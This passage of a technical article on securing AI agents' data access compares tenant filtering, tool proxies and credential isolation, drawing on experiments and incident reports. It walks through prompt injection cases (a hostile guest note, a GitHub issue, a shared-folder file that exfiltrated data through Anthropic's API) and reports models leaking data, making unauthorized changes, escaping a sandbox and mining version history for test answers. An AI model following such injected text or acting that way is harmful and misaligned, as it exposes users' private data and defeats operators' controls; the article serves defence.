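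Except for three control trials with an ordinary task, every trial prompted the model to request another hotel's data. In some, the user's message made a plausible business request for the same figures from a second hotel to prepare a comparison. Others used injected instructions, either a fake system directive or a line hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. A trial counted as a leak if the server returned any row from a hotel other than the working one. The researchers judged this from the server's log because a model's account of its actions may be wrong.

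They ran eight model configurations from five providers. The table shows how often the argument design leaked, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Plausible request | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 (82% to 100%) | 0 of 26 (0% to 13%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 (44% to 100%) | 18 of 36 (34% to 66%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 (44% to 100%) | 27 of 36 (59% to 86%) |
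| Qwen3 4B | 1 of 1 (21% to 100%) | 1 of 2 (9% to 91%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 of 1 (21% to 100%) | 0 of 2 (0% to 66%) |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 15 (0% to 20%) | 0 of 30 (0% to 11%) |
| All | 26 of 41 (48% to 76%) | 46 of 132 (27% to 43%) |

Models asked for the other hotel in 26 of the 41 trials with a plausible request, and the server returned the data in all 26. The server's behavior follows from the design, since a correct check has to pass when the user is entitled to the hotel, so the experiment measured how often models asked. The overall rate of 63% is a poor summary because it mostly reflects how many trials each group got. None of the trials with the GPT-5.6 models leaked, while every trial with the five other configurations did.

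Claude Opus 5 followed none of the 26 injected instructions, yet it supplied the other hotel's figures in all 18 trials with a plausible request. Skill at recognising attacks may not help when an ordinary request contains no sign of one. Several agents raised the question of authorization but gave the figures anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance and included the figures in the same answer.

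This may not be a leak, since the request came in the user's own message and she was entitled to data from all three hotels. If Carla's company lets her compare hotels whenever she likes, the models that complied gave the better service. The result matters for a company that wants to confine her to one hotel at a time, perhaps because the hotels have different owners. The argument design has nowhere to record that limit, so enforcing it depends on the model. This objection doesn't apply to the trials with a hostile guest note, which Gemini followed in 9 of 18.

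Resistance also varied by type of attack. GPT-5.4 mini followed the fake system directive in all 18 trials but never followed the guest note. An operator who tests a model against one kind of injection therefore learns little about its resistance to the other. Switching models may also change the failure rate greatly, even if the operator's own code stays the same.

The written rule worked well where the researchers tried it. None of 33 trials with a plausible request leaked data, which puts the true leak rate below about 10%. The evidence for the rule comes from the 18 Claude trials, because Claude had leaked in all 18 trials without it. The other 15 trials used GPT-5.6 models, which had declined even without the rule. The researchers didn't test the rule on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the models that followed injected instructions most often.

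In the no-argument design, 24 of the 56 agents with a plausible request visibly tried to reach the other hotel, but no such request passed through the tool. Twelve of the 56 still got around the limit because the test setup stored it where the agent could change it. The company's live system instead puts the limit in a signed token. Its server refused all seven kinds of missing or altered credential that the researchers sent, but they did not test whether it accepts a valid one.

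These results come from one company's reservation system. Three of the four researchers work for that company, so they were evaluating their own design, and they did not compare it with a rival one on the same data. Some groups are tiny, with only four trials for each of the two small open models. The argument about the check doesn't depend on the rates, though, because a server that accepts any hotel in the entitlement will return data for the wrong one if the model requests it.

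### Taking the choice away from the model

The paper's remedy is to have `get_reservations` accept a status, a date and a limit, but no hotel. The server works out the user's tenants from a token whose signature it has verified. A gateway in front of the server strips any header in which the client states an identity, so a forged one never reaches the server's code.

Software can misread even a valid token. During development, the company's software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary numbers. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore grant access to the same hotel. The corrected software accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

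Several products offer parts of this. Google's *AuthServices* describes a setting in its database tool server that replaces a tool argument with a field from the user's verified sign-in token, so a value the model supplies has no effect. According to Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents*, its agents can carry session attributes that cannot be overwritten during an interaction, and the customer writes the rules that filter rows by those attributes. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends that an MCP server use the tenant's identity to obtain credentials limited to that tenant.

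Removing the argument doesn't by itself limit Carla's assistant to Alder. The session in the experiment named one hotel, but the production design filters by everything in the user's token, which for Carla means all three hotels. Its stated goal is to confine an agent to the user's entitlement, the same set as in the formula above. Under this design, her assistant can never reach a fourth hotel, even if a developer forgets a check, but a call for tonight's arrivals may return guests from Birch and Cedar along with Alder's.

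To enforce the narrower limit, some component other than the model has to choose Alder. Carla could pick the hotel from a menu in the application, which would then obtain a token for that hotel only, for example through the token exchange described earlier. Baig and colleagues suggest a separate tool that lists the user's hotels, with the server validating the selection. But if the model makes that selection, a hostile note can influence it again, and the model can again reach everything Carla is entitled to see.

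With a narrow token, Carla can't get a comparison of two hotels until she widens the session herself. For someone who compares hotels all day, the operator may reasonably decide to let the session reach all the data that person is entitled to see.

### Applying the filter below the tools

Once the server knows the permitted tenants, it has to restrict every database query to them. If each tool's developer writes that filter by hand, a server with 40 tools and 25 tables has up to 1,000 places where someone can forget it. A query without the filter returns extra rows without raising an error. The filter therefore belongs in a layer that every tool has to use, and there are two main choices for that layer.

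Row-level security puts the filter inside the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as "the row's hotel must be in the current session's list", and the database applies it to every query from any program. Microsoft's SQL Server documentation, *Row-level security*, compares this to adding a filter condition to each query. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database evaluates the rule before almost any condition in the user's own query. If an administrator turns on row security for a PostgreSQL table without writing a rule, users subject to it see no rows.

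Oracle A-Team's *End-to-End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* gives an example with three expense claims. An employee, a manager and a finance officer each ask their assistant to show the claims they can access. Each time, the assistant calls the same tool, which runs the same query. The tool server passes the signed-in user's identity to the database, whose rule gives the employee her own claim, the manager the two that await his approval, and the finance officer all three. The model only picks the tool. Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* describes a similar approach in a product that puts a web interface on a database. The software passes the user's verified details to the database session and switches off response caching for that source, which prevents a stored reply from reaching the wrong user.

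The alternative is to have a single module in the application build every query. The module adds the tenant filter automatically and rejects any query that a developer wrote as plain text. A tool that tries to skip the filter crashes instead of leaking data. The company in the hotel study uses this design in production because its database, MySQL, has no built-in row-level security, and a substitute would have required approved changes to the live database.

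| | Rule in the database | Checkpoint in the application |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the filter in a new tool | The database applies it anyway | The module adds it, or the tool crashes |
| Some code opens its own database connection | The rule still applies, unless the account is exempt | The code can read every tenant's data |
| What the operator must change | Rules on each table, and restricted accounts | Only the application |
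| What people tend to forget | Turning the rule on for a new table | Closing off other routes to the database |

A rule in the database is the stronger protection, but it has gaps. In PostgreSQL, superusers always bypass row security, and so do table owners unless an option applies it to them. If the tool server signs in with the account that created the tables, the rules may have no effect, so an operator has to test them with the account the server uses. SQL Server applies its rules to table owners too.

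Error messages can also reveal hidden rows. In Microsoft's example, a query divides by the difference between an employee's salary and $100,000. The permission rule hides the salary, but a divide-by-zero error reveals that it is exactly $100,000. This is a reason to give a model tools with fixed queries rather than a tool that runs any query the model writes.

### Joined tables

A filter on one table does not protect the other tables in a query. Suppose the tool reads Alder's reservations and looks up each guest's details in a customer table. The filter limits the reservations to Alder. But if a guest first stayed at Birch, her booking at Alder may point to the customer record that Birch created, and the query would then return that record with her contact details.

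Baig and colleagues measured how often this happens in the live hotel data. In one relationship between tables, 15.72% of the rows pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record they inspected included a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed tenants in only 0.0014% of rows. About two-fifths of all relationships crossed tenants at least once. Operators can't predict these rates from table names, so they have to measure their own.

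The company's query module adds the tenant filter to each joined table automatically, which can remove data that a hotel needs. A booking by Birch's former guest would come back without her details, so Alder's front desk would have to keep its own record of her. A separate step masks phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth in every reply. This limits the harm if another filter fails. It leaves guests' names readable because receptionists need them.

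### What the filters cost

Filtering is easy for a user with one hotel, because the database looks up one number in its index, but Carla's token contains a list of hotels. The obvious way to check a row against that list puts the hotel column inside a function, which forces the database to read the whole index instead of jumping to the right entries. On the company's largest indexed table, with a list of three hotels, such a query took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. Turning the list into a small temporary table and matching it against the column returned identical results in 101 milliseconds, about 57 times faster. This rewrite helps only where the hotel column has an index, and about a fifth of the company's tables lacked one.

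The checkpoint slowed down on longer lists of hotels. Its queries took about one second with 10 hotels on the list, but ten seconds with 15, because the database switched to a worse search plan. At 20 hotels the checkpoint was about 6.5 times slower than the form of query that a database rule would use. Baig and colleagues trace most of this slowdown to another missing index, which they couldn't add to the read-only copy they were testing on. In their system, at least, the database rule was both safer and faster for users with many hotels.

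The company also opens a new database connection for every request, so that one user's limits can't remain on a connection that the next user receives. This takes 638 milliseconds per request, about 21 times as long as a typical filtered query. That was measured over a virtual private network, and the delay would be much shorter for a server close to its database. The researchers had previously called this delay negligible and now withdraw that claim. They think reusing connections and resetting the limits each time would be faster, but they have not built this because a faulty reset would cause the leak they want to prevent.

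### Written rules against a proxy

An operator may also want to limit which tools an assistant can use. A common approach is to list the permitted tools in the model's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with a proxy, a program between the model and the tool servers that removes forbidden tools from the list of available tools before the model receives it.

The May 2026 study used a registry of 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and customer records. In each of 200 tasks, an agent with permission for one domain, such as analytics, received a request that best matched a forbidden tool in another, such as payments. A quarter of the requests were directly for the forbidden action, and the others implied it, included a claim of special authority, or put it after a harmless first step. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer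 told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

Three models ran every task under three conditions. With no guidance, the model received the tools of both domains. With a written list, it received the same tools plus an instruction naming the permitted ones and forbidding all others. With the proxy, it received only the permitted tools. The table shows how often each model selected a forbidden tool.

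| Model | No guidance | Written list | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The written list nearly solved the problem for Llama but barely helped Qwen. Haiku did worst on claims of special authority, selecting a forbidden tool in 96% of those cases without guidance and 22% with the list. The proxy's rate is zero by design, because a model can't select a tool that is missing from its tool list. If injected text or a guess leads the model to name a missing tool anyway, the proxy checks the call again before passing it on. The proxy's own processing took a median of 1.5 milliseconds in a test on one machine.

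The rates for written lists probably overstate how often models fail in practice. Uppala forced the models to call a tool in all of these tasks, so they couldn't decline. In a separate test they were free to make no call, and 100 of the requests needed a tool that the agent wasn't allowed to use. With the written list, Haiku made no call in 99% of those cases, while Llama did so in only 13%. All three models are also small, and two date from 2024. The hotel experiment, which used mostly newer models and a different kind of request, found no leaks in 33 trials with a written rule. In both studies a rule in the prompt lowered the failure rate, but nobody can know by how much for a particular model without testing it.

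*AIRGuard* (2026) also found that enforcing the policy outside the prompt reduced attacks more than stating it in the prompt. Attacks succeeded in 22% of cases without protection, 17% when the policy was only in the prompt, and 4% when a separate program checked each tool call before it ran. The protection also reduced useful work, lowering the paper's utility score from 86% to 75%.

Enforcement also catches mistakes when no attack succeeds. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested three models against injected instructions, which reached the models in almost every session. None of the models tried to carry out the attacker's goal in the 209 trials that gave a clear result. But when their calls ran without a check, they made 57 changes to data outside the permissions that the task needed. In trials with an access list, the list refused every such call. It also interfered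 with legitimate work, since the models completed 60 of 68 ordinary tasks with the list and 68 of 69 without it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives another reason to enforce rules outside the model. A prompt leaves no record of a decision, so an auditor can't reconstruct why the model made or withheld a call.

A proxy that filters tools would not have helped Carla, because her assistant is allowed to use `get_reservations` and the mistake was in the hotel number. The operator needs the proxy to control which operations an assistant can perform and the database filter to control which records those operations can reach.

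### When every permission is valid

Some harmful requests pass even with all of this in place. For example, Ana has access to two projects, Harbour and Bridge. A subcontractor who can comment on Harbour but can't see Bridge leaves a comment telling any AI assistant to copy Bridge's tasks into a reply. Ana asks her assistant to summarise the comments. If the model follows the instruction, it reads Bridge's tasks and posts them in a comment on Harbour. Ana has permission to do both, so the server correctly allows each request, and the subcontractor can then read Bridge's tasks.

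Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack on GitHub, where developers store code in public or private repositories. The security firm's researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to the assistant Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing instructions for an AI agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the assistant to look at the open issues.

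The model, Claude Opus 4, followed the instructions. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a proposed change on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching them.

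The server never exceeded the owner's permissions. Invariant Labs states that the flaw is not in the server's code and that GitHub alone can't fix it. The firm sells a scanner for such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the demonstration used no bug in the server and worked because the agent acts through the user's account. The tests are from May 2025, and newer models may resist the text used in the attack, but the server would still allow the same requests from any model.

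A per-user check decides whether a user may perform an operation on a record. In the GitHub case, every operation passed this check, and the harm came from combining them. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* lists the three conditions for the attack: access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the attack. For example, if Ana had approved only `tasks:read` for her assistant, it could not have posted the comment.

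The server would need to know whether a call serves the user's purpose. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil what the user wants, even if the user has permission for it. The paper acknowledges that software usually can't know that set in advance. Its system uses written policies about which sequences of agents, tools and data sources are acceptable, and it blocked every attack in the benchmarks the paper used.

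They also assume that an agent goes beyond the set only when hostile text prompts it to, which looks too generous. The 57 unauthorized changes happened even though no model pursued the attacker's goal. *OverAct* (2026) measures the same tendency without an attacker by comparing the tools an agent calls with the few the task requires. A user who asks a banking assistant for a balance needs one lookup, and the benchmark counts any further call that opens private data.

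A system can apply a cruder rule instead of working out the user's purpose. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the attack it demonstrated. Like confining Carla's session to one hotel, this blocks tasks that span two repositories. A finer rule would let Ana's assistant, after reading Bridge, post only where every reader can also see Bridge, so the comment on Harbour would fail. The tracker could enforce this for its own posts if it recorded what each conversation had read. It couldn't if the assistant sent the tasks out through a separate email server, because only Ana's AI application handles both calls.

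## What does keeping credentials outside the model's execution environment protect?

In the GitHub demonstration, the attacker needed the owner's assistant for every step. An attacker who copies the credential can send requests from their own computer, without the assistant, until somebody notices and cancels the credential. Credential isolation defends against this kind of theft.

The danger is greatest when an assistant writes and runs programs. Suppose Ana asks for a chart of Harbour's delays. The model writes a short script that runs in an execution environment, which is a container or virtual machine for such code. To download Harbour's tasks, the script must send the tracker proof that Ana allows it. The easiest solution is to put Ana's tracker key in an environment variable, a named setting that programs on the machine can read.

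### Why code can copy any key next to it

A program can read whatever its operating system account can read. Ana's chart script could print every environment variable with one line of code, or open nearby settings files and send their contents elsewhere. A sandbox separates the script from the rest of the machine, but it doesn't protect a key stored inside the sandbox.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes the original design of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long tasks. One container held both the credentials and the code that Anthropic's Claude models wrote, so a prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to steal the credentials. With the stolen tokens, an attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this layout as a common choice among agent developers.

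A model may readily copy a key if the request looks ordinary. During an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the model to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as putting the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

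A credential the model can reach is a risk even without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. A model that looks for ways around an obstacle could well try a credential it finds.

The usual setup guides for tool servers on personal computers put keys in a plain-text settings file, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers*, an article that promotes a vendor's own server. Every tool the user installs runs with her permissions, so each one can read the others' keys. Replacing a stolen token may not be enough. SecurityWeek describes an attack by the security firm Mitiga that rerouted Claude Code's tool-server traffic through the attacker's machine, which let the attacker collect the tokens. The planted code restored the rerouting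 whenever the settings reloaded, so it captured the replacement tokens too.

### A broker that adds the key to outgoing requests

A credential broker is a service outside the execution environment that adds credentials to approved outgoing requests. With a broker, Ana's script would get Harbour's tasks like this:

1. The script sends its request for the tasks without a key, or with a meaningless placeholder.
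2. Network rules route the request through the broker.
3. The broker identifies the session that sent the request and checks whether that session may contact the tracker.
4. It adds Ana's key and sends the request to the tracker over its own encrypted connection.
5. The tracker returns the tasks, and the broker passes them to the script.

The broker has to change the request on the way, which encryption normally prevents. The script can send the request directly to the broker, which then opens the encrypted connection to the outside service. Alternatively, the operator can install a certificate in the environment so that the broker can decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again.

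OpenAI recommends a broker for its Agents API, a service for building agents. In the example in OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, tools in the environment send their requests to an external proxy, which adds limited credentials for approved destinations. Developers have to set this up themselves. Vercel builds a similar function into the firewall around its sandboxes, where customers can run the code for Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the firewall adds credentials at the network boundary, so they never enter the sandbox.

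OpenAI's design keeps the developer's application key, which can start sessions and use models, outside the execution environment. But a program called the executor runs inside it and needs an environment key to connect to OpenAI. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read this key. The only API action the key authorizes is connecting environments, so an attacker who steals it gains much less than one who steals the application key.

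A secrets manager, which stores keys in encrypted form, doesn't replace the broker. If the operator's software fetches Ana's key from the manager and puts it in an environment variable at startup, the script can still read it. OpenAI makes the same point about stored secrets.

A broker can also leak a key through a reply. Some web services have testing functions that return a copy of the request, including its headers. If the broker adds Ana's key to such a request, the script receives the key in the reply. The operator therefore has to approve particular functions of the tracker rather than its whole address, or make the broker remove the key from replies.

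### A vault that supplies the user's token for each call

A broker serves programs that contact other systems themselves. When the model calls a tool, the request doesn't have to come from the execution environment at all. Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents on this basis by moving the harness, the program that calls the model and passes on its tool calls, out of the container. If Ana's firm used the service, a call to the tracker would work as follows:

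1. Ana signs in to the tracker, and the firm's software stores her token in a vault, a protected store for credentials.
2. The software starts a session for Ana and names her vault.
3. The model generates a `list_tasks` call. The call goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find Ana's tracker token in the vault, and calls the tracker's tool server with it.
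5. The proxy returns the tasks.

Neither the harness nor the code in the sandbox receives Ana's tracker token. The security blogger hi120ki writes in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that the vault can also renew expired OAuth tokens itself. The service also looks up credentials again during a session, so a replacement token takes effect without a restart.

Anthropic's Managed Agents uses a Git repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox at the start, then connects the token to the local copy's remote, Git's record of where to send changes. Code in the sandbox can then upload and download changes, and Anthropic states that the agent never handles the token.

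That doesn't settle whether code in the sandbox could read the token. Git normally stores a remote's address in a plain-text file, `.git/config`, and any program that can open the file can read a token in that address. hi120ki concludes that the sandbox contains no tokens, but also describes this one as embedded in the remote. Anthropic doesn't explain where it stores the token, so a customer should check that file from inside a session. Until then, it is safest to treat the token as readable and restrict it to the one repository.

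Even when credentials are kept outside the sandbox, code running inside it can read the files there, including any results of earlier calls that the model saved. If Ana's chart script stores Harbour's tasks in a spreadsheet, later code in the same session can open it without a credential.

### A short-lived token when something must be inside

Some software can't work without a credential of its own. A command-line program may not start without a key, or the environment may have to prove to a broker which session it belongs to. In these cases, the operator can put a token in the environment that covers only the current job and soon expires.

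Anthropic keeps credentials outside the model's execution environment in Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and never enter the virtual machine. For each session, the virtual machine receives a separate token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without signing the user out.

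The session token is inside the virtual machine, so an operator should assume that hostile code there can copy it. The code can also read the folder the user has shared with Cowork. This protection doesn't cover tool servers that the user installs on her own computer, because Cowork runs them there rather than in the virtual machine. Anthropic treats them like any other software the user chooses to install.

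An access token's short lifetime limits the damage from theft only if code in the execution environment can't renew the token. Sign-in systems often issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens. If the refresh token is also in the environment, a thief can copy it and keep renewing access. The operator has to keep the refresh token outside and have an outside program deliver each new access token.

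A key that lasts 90 days is valid for 8,640 times as long as a token that lasts 15 minutes, but a program can still do a lot in 15 minutes. If the tracker accepts 50 requests a second from Ana's account, a thief could make 45,000 requests before the token expired, which might be enough to copy everything the token gives access to.

Anthropic's engineers therefore argue against relying on narrow tokens alone. Limiting a token means predicting what a model can't do with it, and they expect such predictions to fail as models improve. They prefer to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox, though Cowork's session token shows that this isn't always practical, even for Anthropic.

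### What an attacker can still do

The table compares these designs after hostile code has started running in Ana's execution environment.

| What the code attempts | Long-lived key in the environment | Key held by a broker or vault | Short-lived, narrow token in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the credential | Succeeds | Fails, unless a reply contains it | Succeeds |
| Use it from another computer | Succeeds, unless the tracker restricts addresses | Fails, because there is nothing to take away | Can succeed until the token expires |
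| Use it next week | Succeeds until somebody cancels the key | Fails | Fails |
| Read Harbour during the session | Succeeds | Succeeds if the broker or proxy passes the request | Succeeds if the token covers Harbour |
| Delete tasks during the session | Succeeds if the key allows it | Succeeds if the hidden key allows it and the broker or proxy passes the request | Fails if the token only allows reading |

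As long as the key stays hidden, a broker prevents hostile code from copying it, using it elsewhere or using it after the session. The broker doesn't prevent misuse during the session, because hostile code can request Harbour's tasks through it just as the chart script does, and the broker adds Ana's key to both requests.

Misuse during a session can have lasting effects. The attacker keeps any data that has left the environment, and the code may also use Ana's access to create new access. Many services let a signed-in user issue a new API key or invite another person to a project. If the broker passes on a request to create a key, the tracker's reply contains a new credential that the code can copy and use after the session ends. An operator who relies on isolation should block functions that create keys, invite users or change permissions.

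Isolation can also make misuse harder to notice. Companies often install security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers. Anthropic reports that this software can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the machine appears to it as a single closed process. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but can't monitor activity live. hi120ki found a similar gap in Managed Agents, which records every tool call but gives customers no way to monitor individual processes in the sandbox.

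### Why an approved destination grants everything reachable there

Operators usually combine credential isolation with a list of web addresses that the environment may contact, so code that steals a file or key cannot send it anywhere else. This works only if an attacker cannot collect stolen data through any of the approved addresses.

An outside report to Anthropic showed how a list of allowed destinations can fail. Cowork can't run unless its virtual machine can reach Anthropic's API. In the attack, a file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with that key. The network proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its list, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

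The user's own credentials stayed safe in the keychain, but the attack didn't need them. Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the address offers, including uploads to strangers' accounts.

The same reasoning applies to other services. Suppose Ana's environment is allowed to contact only the tracker, where anyone can open a free account. Hostile code could use an attacker's tracker key to copy Harbour's files into the attacker's own project. A list of approved destinations that includes GitHub permits uploads to any repository for which the code has a key. Many operators also approve public registries for downloading software packages, and some of these accept uploads from anyone with an account.

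Anthropic's fix adds a second proxy, which checks whose credential each request carries. It allows only requests with the session token that Cowork gave that virtual machine, so an upload with someone else's key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork requests from other customers' requests. Code that took control of the machine's operating system might therefore tamper with the proxy.

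A broker can apply a similar rule to other services by removing any credential that the code supplies and adding only the one for the current session. This is harder for services that also accept keys in the web address or the body of a request, because the broker has to check those places too. The operator can limit access further by approving only particular functions, such as reading tasks.

According to hi120ki, Managed Agents by default allows network access to everything except a safety blocklist, though customers can choose a stricter mode that allows only approved hosts. In the default mode, the vault still hides Ana's tracker token, but a script can send the tasks it has downloaded almost anywhere.

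### When the holder sends the credentials to the wrong place

Isolation moves a credential from one program to another, and the program that receives it must then protect it. Attackers may break into a provider's store of tokens, as they did at Composio. The program can also send a credential to the wrong recipient by mistake, which a flaw in MCP's official Python SDK allowed. That flaw became known in September 2026.

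The flaw was in the SDK's client code. After a tool server names its authorization server, the client obtains a description that lists that service's addresses. One is the sign-in page that the user sees. Another is the address where the client exchanges its authorization code for an access token. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), which reports the maintainers' advisory, the SDK did not always check this information. A malicious tool server could exploit this in the following way:

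1. It supplies a description that names the user's real sign-in service but gives the attacker's address for the exchange.
2. The user sees the genuine sign-in page and approves the request.
3. The client sends the authorization code to the attacker, along with its client secret (the password that identifies the application) and the random secret from PKCE.
4. The attacker presents all three to the real service and receives a valid access token.

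PKCE doesn't help, because the client hands over the matching secret too. The check that MCP introduced in July against mix-up attacks would probably not help either, because the genuine service returns the code. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test and got a token with every permission the application held.

Applications that sign in without a user were at greater risk because they need only a client secret. Nobody has to approve the sign-in, and a stolen secret works until somebody changes it. The flaw's severity rating is 7.5 out of 10 for these applications and 6.5 for those where a user has to start the sign-in.

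The advisory limits the flaw to applications that meet all of these conditions:

- They use the SDK as a client over a network connection, in versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 or 2.0.0 to 2.1.1.
- They rely on one of the SDK's own OAuth components to sign in.
- They hold credentials for a real service and can connect to a tool server that they don't fully control.

Servers built with the SDK were not vulnerable, and neither were clients that attach tokens they obtained elsewhere, so a vault's proxy that only attaches stored tokens would have been safe. A proxy that used the SDK to sign in could have sent its client secret to an attacker, even though no sandboxed code could read that secret.

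Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released on 7 September, contain the fix. The client now determines the expected authorization server before it fetches the description, and rejects the description if it names a different one. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) adds that version 1.30.0 stores client registrations separately for each authorization server. If a tool server later names a different authorization server, the client registers again instead of sending its old credentials to the new one.

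For two components that sign in without a person, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". The operator obtains these credentials in advance, so the SDK can't determine which service they belong to without the `issuer` setting. Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials* describes this setting as the name of the authorization server that the credentials belong to, and the protocol's sample code includes it. An operator who upgrades but leaves it out is still vulnerable and may not realise it, because Python hides the warning from SDK version 1.30.0 by default. Version 3.0 will require the setting.

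A third component, now deprecated, has no `issuer` setting, so its users have to switch to one of the other two. Every operator should clear stored client registrations once after upgrading, because the old ones aren't tied to a particular service. An operator whose client may have connected to an untrusted server should also change that client's secret and revoke its tokens.

The weakness was public before it was fixed. *mcp oauth metadata credential theft*, by the researcher felixbillieres, had already described combining the genuine sign-in page with an attacker's exchange address, and had suggested a fix. The Hacker News found no entry for the flaw in the CVE list as of 29 September, so a company that relies on that list to find vulnerable software could have missed it.

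The same SDK could also misdirect a key through a redirect, a reply that tells a client to try another address. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports that affected versions followed redirects to any host and sent it custom headers, which might include an API key. The September releases follow redirects only within the same origin, apart from upgrades to an encrypted connection on the same host. Credential brokers need this rule too. If a broker approves the tracker's address, adds Ana's key and then follows a redirect to another company, that company receives the key.

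### Whose permissions does the hidden credential carry?

Hiding a credential doesn't change what it can do. If a vault holds one administrator key for all the tracker's customers, Ben's mistaken request for Harbour still succeeds, as it did with the shared credential on the tool server.

Separate credentials for Ana and Ben prevent this only if the software picks the right one. In Managed Agents, the customer's software names a vault when it starts a session. A workspace is the part of a customer's account that holds its agents, and hi120ki points out that anyone in it with access to an API key can use its vaults. Anthropic's console warns users about this when they save a credential. If one employee starts a session with a colleague's vault, the agent works with the colleague's permissions.

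Hi120ki's remedy is to let only administrators use the console and to give everyone else a separate sign-in page, where they can store only their own credentials. When a user starts a session, the software identifies her from her verified sign-in and looks up her vault. It must not accept a vault number from the user's request, for the same reason that a tool server must not accept a user name from the model.

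Even the right person's credential may carry more permissions than the task requires. According to hi120ki, the vault can't narrow a token's OAuth scopes. If Ana approved both reading and editing when she signed in, her stored token allows both in every session. The customer can block the editing tools for a particular agent, which limits what the model can call through the proxy, but the token keeps both permissions. To narrow the token, the customer has to request fewer scopes when Ana signs in.

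## How do server-side enforcement and credential isolation compare, failure by failure?

An operator has to decide whether a credential sits inside or outside the execution environment, and separately whether it carries one user's authority or everyone's. Research often studies these two questions apart. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on how an agent gets limited credentials that a service can trace to a person, and notes that work on access control assumes some way of doing this.

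The two decisions produce four designs:

| | Everyone's authority | One user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the execution environment | Shared key inside: an administrator's key in an environment variable | Per-user key inside: Ana's own key in a settings file |
| Outside the execution environment | Shared key outside: one key on the tool server, used for every caller | Per-user key outside: a vault that supplies Ana's token for her calls |

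With server-side enforcement, the tool server checks each call against the caller's permissions. This works properly only if the calling code has no key to the system behind the server, because code with a key can contact that system directly and skip the check.

### An illustrative example with 200 users

The numbers in this example are invented. A company gives 200 employees an AI assistant. A document service holds 500 private documents for each employee, 100,000 in all, and nobody may read a colleague's. Each employee's assistant can call a tool server and can run code in an execution environment of its own. The example also assumes the following:

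- A shared key opens all 100,000 documents, and a per-user key opens its owner's 500.
- Keys last for months and work from any computer.
- The company's platform keeps every key in one store, including the keys that it copies into execution environments.
- Only one thing fails at a time.

The table counts the documents that each failure could expose to someone who shouldn't read them. These are upper limits, not forecasts.

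| Failure | Shared key inside | Shared key outside | Per-user key inside | Per-user key outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text steers Ana's agent | 100,000: its code can use the key directly and skip the server's check | 500: the server's check limits the agent to Ana's documents | 500: the key opens only Ana's documents | 500: the check and the key both limit the agent to Ana's documents |
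| The tool server omits its permission check | 100,000: the document service accepts the key for any document | 100,000: the document service accepts the key for any document | 0: the document service refuses requests for other users' documents | 0: the document service refuses requests for other users' documents |
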